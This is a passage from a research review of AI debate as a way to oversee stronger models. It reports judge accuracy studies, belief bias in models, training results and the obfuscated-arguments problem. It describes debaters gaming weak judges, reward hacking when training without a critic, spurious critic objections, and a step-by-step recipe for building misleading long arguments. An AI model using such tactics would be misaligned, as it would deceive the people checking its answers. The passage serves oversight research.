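About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from the oracle. The judge asked about a statement by the honest debater that was true, or nearly true, and the oracle said "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text says that the party paid and doesn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no" instead, which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

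Checking a fact helps only a judge who can tell whether that fact matters. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from its own reasoning. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and counted this as support for that debater's answer. A layperson would make the same mistake by looking up whether rifampicin is an antibiotic, finding that it is, and trusting Argument B more.

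The larger judge's mistakes are partly due to the design, because a better oracle would remove many of them. But judges with good tools can also defer to a bad source. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that checked whether a database migration had worked. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false warning, supposedly from an expert, and judged the migration a failure.

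The percentages for up to five queries are less precise than 318 debates would normally give, because the debates cover only 106 questions, three times each, and a judge that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If the three debates on a question always had the same result, the sample would in effect be 106, and the smaller judge's rise from 18.6% to 26.1% could easily be chance. The larger judge's rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is less likely to be chance. The perfect score with 20 queries comes from only 39 debates, so the true error rate could be as high as 9%.

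### Did the judge follow the logic?

With no queries, the larger judge was right in 98% of debates about a fictional continent. This shows that a judge can sometimes do without knowledge of the particular facts, at least when it hears both sides and the liar isn't very good. The judge could not have identified the true answer from the logical structure of the arguments alone, because a debate of the same form would have supported the opposite answer if the description had given the gains to the rival and the losses to the Compact.

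The judge had other clues. In a sample debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater conceded that the Compact's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output, and could only call the figure misleading. A judge can notice a concession like that without background knowledge. If the debater had denied the facts or invented more favorable ones, the judge would have had to decide whom to believe. The judge could also draw on what it knew about real blockades and real iron. The right answers may also have looked better even without a debate. The right answer about the blockade gives a figure and the wrong one doesn't, and the experiment had no condition in which the judge chose between the answers without a debate.

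Llama 3.3 70B also did poorly on a direct test of logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. Llama 3.3 70B was right 69.8% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 52.5%. The same model judged 98% of the debates correctly, which it is unlikely to have done by following their logic.

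### Conclusions that sound true

One reason why people and models misjudge such arguments is belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject a valid one because its conclusion is not. In the classic study, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed. The arguments were of this kind:

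> No addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though everybody knows this is true, because both premises would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion.

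| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, the argument's validity made no difference to whether people accepted it. In two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, about two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even when the instructions stressed logical necessity more. People make the same mistake with simpler arguments. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* reports a test of the argument that all flowers fade and all roses fade, so all roses are flowers. Only 4% of untrained participants and 10% of trained ones saw that the conclusion does not follow.

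Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reviews several theories. On one, people accept conclusions they believe without checking the argument, and examine it only when they don't believe the conclusion. On another, they do examine the argument but don't realise that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them. Reasoning from the premises to the conclusion seems to reduce the bias but doesn't prevent it. When Evans and colleagues asked students to think aloud, about a quarter of the transcripts showed them reasoning in this order. In those, students accepted the invalid but believable conclusions 54% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% in transcripts where they started from the conclusion.

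Belief bias gives an advantage to readers who know nothing about the subject. A layperson has no opinion about CYP2C9, and so may judge better than a pharmacist whether a conclusion about the enzyme follows from stated premises. But the pharmacist's disbelief also prompts a search for the false premise in Argument B, and a layperson gets no such warning. Many laypeople also know just enough to be misled, because cutting the dose of one strong drug when adding another sounds like ordinary caution.

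Language models show the same bias, as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found with earlier systems. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested newer ones, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. These are the shares of right answers for two of the models:

| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
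|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, implausible | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, plausible | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it lost 39 points on valid arguments with implausible conclusions and 31 points on invalid arguments with plausible ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure bias as the average of the two, which is 35 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this bias to about 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B and to between one and two points for Qwen3-14B.

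Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. A model's internal state while it processes a text is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over arguments the model labelled valid, then subtracted the average for arguments it labelled invalid. The result closely resembled the difference between the averages for statements the model labelled true and statements it labelled false. Adding this true-minus-false difference to the model's internal state could make it label an invalid argument valid.

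Step-by-step reasoning does not always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the written steps often carry the same bias and justify whatever sounds plausible.

Poddar and colleagues report that the four best models they tested had a gap of less than two points between easy cases, where logic and belief agree, and hard ones. Weaker models had gaps of up to 46.9 points, and Llama 3.3 70B, which judged the invented worlds, had a gap of 31.6 points. These figures exaggerate the bias. The totals in the paper imply that 58 of the 76 valid arguments counted as hard cases because their conclusions were unbelievable or made of nonsense words. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore show a gap of 52 points even if it had no beliefs. Llama 3.3 70B rejected more than half of the valid arguments, which alone would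 produce a gap of about 23 points.

For arguments this short, developers can now avoid the problem. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition on judging syllogisms in which the leading systems scored 100% and the content of the arguments didn't affect their judgments. The ITLC team achieved this by translating each argument into logical form and having a program decide whether it was valid. Someone still has to judge whether the premises are true, which is harder for an outsider. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right may be just as unreliable about the reasoning, because the steps draw on the same knowledge as the answer.

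### An experiment that could settle it

None of these experiments kept the arguments the same while varying how well the judges understood the field. Researchers could do this by inventing a branch of pharmacology. They would write a handbook of fictional drugs and enzymes, with many exceptions, and then write pairs of arguments like A and B that differ only in the name of the drug. Half of the judges would study the handbook for several days and the other half would never see it.

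Every argument would come in several versions. The shortest would give only the prescription and the advice, the next would add the premise about the enzyme, and the longest would include the handbook's evidence for that premise. Half of the wrong arguments would depend on a false premise, and the rest would contain only true premises but fail because of an exception that the text doesn't mention. Some judges would also read a plainly worded objection from an opponent who had studied the handbook.

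Several precautions would avoid the earlier problems. Each judge should see only one step from any argument, much as each participant in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) evaluated a single debate. AI judges could use the method of *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), which assesses a step using only the question and the steps before it. The researchers should decide in advance how to combine judgements. They would need about 360 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. On the shortest versions, judges who hadn't seen the handbook should score 50%, and a higher score would mean that they could infer answers from the wording.

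If these judges caught up with the trained ones on both the false premises and the exceptions as the arguments got longer, that would be strong evidence for the formal checkers. If they caught up only on the false premises, writing out the steps would protect a reader from Argument B but not from Argument A when the patient is renewing the fluconazole. If they caught up on the exceptions only after reading an objection, the improvement would come from the opponent, as proponents of debate expect.

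This design could not test knowledge that experts gain from cases and cannot write down, though, because a handbook contains only what can be written down. To test that knowledge, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with real pharmacists and laypeople, using past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. The pharmacists would first write down everything they considered relevant to each case. If laypeople who read these notes still predicted the outcomes much less well than the pharmacists did, then either the notes leave out something the pharmacists know or the laypeople cannot use them. Giving the same notes to pharmacists who had not seen the case would show which.

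## Do judges of whole debates reach the true answer?

A judge who is unreliable on isolated steps might still do well in a debate, where an opponent can point out the weak step and explain what is wrong with it. To test this, researchers take questions whose answers they know, have one debater argue for each answer, and count how often the judge chooses the right one. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, but some judges could do better than that without a debate. If a judge gets 75% of the questions right both alone and after debates, the debates have not improved the judge's accuracy. The results so far depend on whether the judge only lacks access to a particular text or lacks the knowledge and skill needed to answer.

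### Judges who have not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had a judge choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. The science-fiction stories averaged 27,700 characters and came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted quotations to show that they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

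Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a coin toss decided which answer the expert argued for and the expert had twice as much space as a debater. They also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but all the judges were human.

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
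|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The judges could hardly ever guess the answer beforehand, so nearly all of their accuracy above 50% came from the sessions. Michael and colleagues estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5%, because a few questions were ambiguous or wrong. Judges were ten points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy. That difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent even though the same few people judged many of them.

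The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 13 of the 25 consultancies they got wrong, judges never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest debater can quote that evidence. In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in six the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

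The debate format did not improve results with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much as the human experts and often repeated itself.

Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same collection of stories in 2024, with language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who answered without the story or any debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael highlights their finding that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Proponents of debate hope for this result because training will make debaters more persuasive whether or not it makes them more honest. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, but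 Michael warns that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who believes the consultant that often regardless of the truth scores 50%, however good the consultant is. Samuel Arnesen, Michael and a colleague later trained a better-calibrated judge, trained a Llama model to debate, and again found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

### What a verified quotation supplies

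These successes depend on quotations that neither side can forge. Human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters of text. That was usually enough because the judge already had the other background knowledge needed. Someone who learns from a quotation that a character burned a letter unread doesn't need an expert to explain what that suggests about the character's feelings. If a quotation is misleading out of context, the opponent can quote the next paragraph and explain why it matters. Ought's rules for its film-review experiment did not allow this.

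Quotations would work for some disputes about warfarin. Against Argument B, an opponent could quote the drug label, which lists rifampin as an inducer of CYP2C9, though the judge would still have to find out what an inducer does. Against Argument A, the opponent could quote the clinic's notes when the patient is renewing a course of fluconazole. But if a pharmacist thinks, from seeing hundreds of similar patients, that a patient is likely to bleed, there may be no sentence to quote.

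So a debate about a hidden text is partly a way of finding the relevant passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Every AI judge, even the weakest, did better with the whole article than with any debate about it. Debate is still useful when the source is too long for the judge to read. But a good score on these tasks doesn't show that debate would help a judge who had read everything and could not understand it.

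### Judges who lack the skill

Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in which no information was hidden from the judge. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and turned them into choices between two answers. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered college subjects, common misconceptions, artificial logic puzzles, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The ninth asked college-level questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four language models of different strengths, all from 2024 or earlier.

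Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

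Debate made no significant difference on the questions about images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. That model was also the debater, so it had no stronger system to learn from. The middle two judges, which are the most informative for oversight, benefited slightly or not at all. Longer debates did not help, and neither did letting each debater pick the best of four drafts. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, which would make these judges worse than they could be.

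Tests with newer models give a clearer idea of when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports tests on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the judge saw the whole problem. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and defended it, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for recognising right answers and wrong ones. The last column gives the share of reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

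| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
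| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tried to verify the critic's objection. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less than it did without a critic and mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs can't establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. Like a verified quotation, this gives the judge evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the critic. A layperson who is told that a drug induces CYP2C9 can't check the claim this way.

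### When the consultant is wrong half the time

Debate's record looks best when compared with consultants who argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this comparison because guessing then gives 50% accuracy in both formats, and because it represents a worst case for training on human feedback, in which the system has learned to sound right whether or not it is. But the AI systems people consult are usually right more than half the time, and a user can do well by believing them.

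The human consultancies show how much this matters. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. For the overall figure to be 74%, they must have been right in about 88% of the sessions with an honest consultant. If these rates stayed the same and the consultant argued for the right answer in a share r of cases, the judge's accuracy would be

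> 88% × r + 60% × (1 − r)

| Consultant is right | Judge's accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy of always believing the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% |
| 86% | 84% | 86% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

If the consultant were right 86% of the time, debate's advantage would disappear, and a judge who believed everything would do slightly better than either. Real judges would probably trust the consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would change the rates.

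Debate can still be useful for checking a system that is right more often than the judge. Suppose that a system answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, an opponent argues against every answer, and the judge is right 84% of the time whichever side is correct. The judge will accept 798 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Replacing the system's answers with the judge's verdicts would lower accuracy from 95% to 84%, but 99% of the answers that the judge accepts are right. The judge also rejects 194 answers, of which only 42 are wrong, so a rejection is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of an error. These figures are optimistic, because the questions that the system gets wrong are probably harder to judge too.

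Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments allow this kind of comparison between open consultancy and open debate. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether the answer it chose was right or wrong. In open debate, one debater argued for the answer it chose and another argued against it. Judges then caught wrong choices much more often, but also rejected somewhat more right ones. They were less accurate overall than in open consultancy on the tasks with hidden articles, and about equally accurate on the others. For training, catching wrong answers may matter more, because a model rewarded for wrong answers will learn to repeat them.

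*Confirmation bias* (AAAI 2026) recommends open consultancy as a baseline. According to the paper, no known published test had shown an oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

### Human judges and their opinions

In that paper's main experiment, people checked an AI system's answers without a debate, but they lacked the kind of knowledge that a short quotation might not supply. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

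GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants ended up right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they did no better by researching the questions than they would have by believing GPT-4. They updated less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, but their confidence in the wrong answers still rose during the research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Domain experts later looked at the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

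A debate might have helped, because an opponent would look for the contradicting evidence. The researchers tried a minimal version in a pilot with 192 people, who could talk to GPT-3.5 about similar questions. Half also read one AI-written argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for GPT-3.5 alone. Neither argument included a response to the other, so the pilot provides little evidence about a proper debate.

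*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who had their own opinions, using claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy, again with the consultant wrong half the time, lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges prompted to imitate particular people and their beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for those people.

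*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) uses stronger debaters and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts in science and technology, such as whether the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022 or only the first petascale one. Each side wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges were non-experts recruited through Prolific, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. They made 507 decisions across five conditions. In the main debate condition, their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

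The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate condition, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, so its expected score would have risen to 50% if its members had ignored the debate and guessed again. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. In addition, no subject experts checked the statements.

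Judges' confidence partly indicated who had benefited from the debate. Among all judges of debates, including those who went on to discuss the question in groups, 61% were right. Of the 28% who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

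AI judges in the same study already knew many of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%, a drop that isn't due to chance. The researchers also used prompts to give AI judges a false belief about the topic. With such a prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%.

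Adding more AI judges did not fix this. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they switched more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed five models, from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had prompts describing different people, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

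### Training debaters on the verdicts

In all of these experiments except Arnesen's, the debaters were people or models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training is a harder test of the judge, because the debaters learn from thousands of verdicts what this judge will believe. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters this way on competition-style mathematics problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it criticised Alice's solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both texts and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

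When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With Bob, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model that trained on the right answers. The stability matters more than this small gain of about two points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

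Debate worked here only with a limit on how much Bob could write. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, whether or not he was right, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining complicated objections. In a related 2026 mathematics experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as Alice's accuracy improved. The earlier calculation about Argument A relied on the assumption that the judge never accepts an exception Bob has made up. These results show that a judge may well accept one, and that training can teach Bob to invent it.

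An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting Alice answer Bob made up for it. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rebuttals hardly ever change a verdict. Rebuttals may be valuable only when someone has trained the critic to mislead.

### Knowledge that no quotation contains

The most convincing gains come from tasks where the judge can rely on something other than the debaters' word, such as a verified quotation or a program the judge can trace by hand. The evidence for a benefit is weaker for tasks where people judged unfamiliar facts that they could not look up. Even those facts were easy to state. A judge who trusted the debater could learn in one sentence that Frontier was an exascale machine. None of these experiments isolates knowledge that is harder to pass on, such as what a pharmacist has learned from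 hundreds of patients.

A test with past patients, like the one suggested earlier for single steps, would also work for whole debates. Researchers would ask whether each warfarin patient's next INR was above the target range. Everyone would see the same complete file, up to the day before that INR was measured, so no debater would have a hidden fact to quote. Researchers would first have to confirm that pharmacists predict these results much better than laypeople do from the same files, because otherwise a debate would have no expert knowledge to convey.

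Pairs of equally good pharmacists would then argue for opposite answers before lay judges, with a bonus for winning. A second group of laypeople would decide from the file alone, and a third would also get one pharmacist's honest prediction and track record. Suppose that laypeople alone are right 55% of the time and pharmacists 80%. If lay judges of debates were right only 58% of the time, debate would have conveyed little of the pharmacists' knowledge. If they were right 75% of the time, it would have conveyed most of it, but a layperson who simply believed a pharmacist would still do better. To justify the effort of debate, its judges would have to be right more often than the group given the honest prediction, or at least identify which predictions were likely to be wrong. Detecting a difference between 75% and 85% would take about 250 independent judgements in each group, ideally about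 different patients.

The same records could make pharmacists the weaker judge. If a network trained on 100,000 patients predicted the test results better than pharmacists did, two copies of a system with access to its predictions could debate in front of a pharmacist. The pharmacist would understand the arguments about enzymes but wouldn't know what the network had learned from the other patients.

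## Can an opponent find the false step in a long argument?

Debate needs an opponent who can say where an argument goes wrong. In a long argument, the opponent may be certain that the conclusion is false but not know which step to dispute. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people.

### How the problem appeared

One research team tested debate on physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They wanted judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics, so they accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

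Dishonest debaters started with simple tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the new rules made them state separate claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim. Others used a word in one sense early on and in another sense later. To catch this, the team let opponents question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But they found no rule that stopped a debater who built a long argument like this:

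1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, and defend both of these statements in the same way.

If the answer is wrong, the resulting argument must contain a mistake, but its author doesn't know where it is either. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, such arguments could be made for every physics question they had been studying.

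They also give a version in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend F, which both debaters know is false. She picks a statement A that neither of them can assess and makes two claims: "A" and "if A, then F". Logicians count an "if … then" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of Alice's claims is false:

| | "A" | "If A, then F" |
|---|---|---|
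| A is true | True | False |
| A is false | False | True |

Bob knows that one claim is false, but he can't say which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again using another statement that neither debater can assess. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps, and one is false. If Bob and the judge check ten steps at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the false one. For an even chance, they would need to check 500.

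Suppose that Alice's argument is honest and all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still claim that one of them is wrong and that he can't tell which. An honest Bob would say the same about the flawed argument. Checking ten steps will reveal no error in the honest argument, but 99% of the time it will reveal none in the flawed one either. A judge who gave Alice's claim a 50% chance of being true should therefore raise that only to 50.3% after ten checks that find no error.

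Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but the same is true of many honest ones. An obfuscated argument isn't what convinced its author of the conclusion, but an honest expert may also have to give the judge a different argument from the one that convinced them. In the two honest physics arguments that the team partly wrote out, the two sides' confidence in any single step differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). Confidence of 96% in each of 30 independent steps gives only 29% confidence in the whole argument, so people can disagree strongly about a conclusion while hardly disagreeing about any step.

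Bob can be sure of the answer without being able to find the mistake in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. If Alice says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, Bob can prove that one of these statements is false, but he would need to learn something about the factors to know which. In the earlier debate about the primes up to 16, Bob could count the primes in each half himself. In the 2018 theory, debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always make a similar check.

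Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his proof that the number isn't prime, so Alice's failure to find a mistake in that proof is stronger evidence than his failure to find one in her argument. The honest side in the physics debates had no such explanation.

An expert's knowledge can have the same effect as the fast test. A pharmacist may know from experience that patients on rifampicin need more warfarin, yet be unable to find the mistake in a thousand-step argument about enzyme chemistry that concludes otherwise. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) argues similarly that an AI system may use methods it learned in training to solve a problem in far fewer steps than an argument people can judge step by step would need. If that argument needed the square of the number of steps,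 10,000 steps would become 100 million. Both debaters might then know the answer but be unable to search the long argument for a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw. This is possible if the argument is small or robust, meaning that many steps have to be wrong before the conclusion fails. For example, if at least 100 steps in a 1,000-step argument had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, ten random checks of an argument with a false conclusion would find a wrong step about 65% of the time. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by small or robust arguments.

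*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob give Alice a related problem that he has built around a secret solution. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask Alice whether the product has a factor below X. If she can't answer, the judge has reason to think she was only guessing about RSA-2048. This approach works in some of the post's examples and fails in others.

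### Betting on the direction of the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which Bob never has to point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the proofs. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Slightly simplified, the debate goes like this:

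1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a few points to the extent that Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or makes no bet.
3. Alice divides the claim into subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new probabilities imply. On average, Alice wins the difference if she bet in the right direction and loses it if she bet in the wrong one.
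5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it, with higher stakes.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice's last bet pays the difference between that judgement and Bob's probability.

Take the false argument with 1,000 steps, and suppose that Alice divides each claim into ten subclaims, three times. Both debaters know that exactly one of the final steps is false, but not which one. Bob can give these probabilities:

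| Claims at this level | Bob's probability that the one Alice picks is true |
|---|---|
| 1 (the conclusion) | 0% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice's earlier bets win nothing on average. At the end, if she bets that 99.9% is too low, she wins 0.001 points 999 times out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points once, which averages to zero. Betting that 99.9% is too high also averages to zero. So Alice gains nothing on average by lying, even though Bob never found the false step.

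Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her from gaining by lying. This holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob also needs to adapt to Alice's current strategy, so they recommend training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained. Calling his computing power "comparable" is generous, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion when q is ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the right answers, so developers who lack them would have to hope that ordinary training produces such a Bob.

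### How an honest debater can lose

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and Alice knows this, but Bob dishonestly gives the same probabilities. Alice bets that 99.9% is too low and wins 0.001 points, hardly more than the zero she would earn by lying. Bob loses only those 0.001 points for denying a true conclusion.

To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments that are stable. Let ε be the largest probability that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. An argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors occur together,

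> probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

In the example, Bob's probability for each of the ten subclaims is wrong by only 10 percentage points, but his probability for the conclusion is wrong by 100, so ρ has to be at least 10. If the protocol had set its stakes for a ρ of 4, an honest Bob would have given Alice about 0.004 points at the start. By lying, Bob keeps those points and loses only 0.001 points later.

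(An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.)

Without stability, the protocol loses completeness, the guarantee that an honest Alice can win. It keeps soundness, which here means that a dishonest Alice can't gain on average. A company could therefore run the protocol without knowing whether the arguments were stable, but the protocol would reject some right answers. Alice needs only one stable argument for each answer. If she can't construct one, the protocol rejects her answer even when both debaters know it is right, because it can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

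### Sixty-six papers out of ninety-nine

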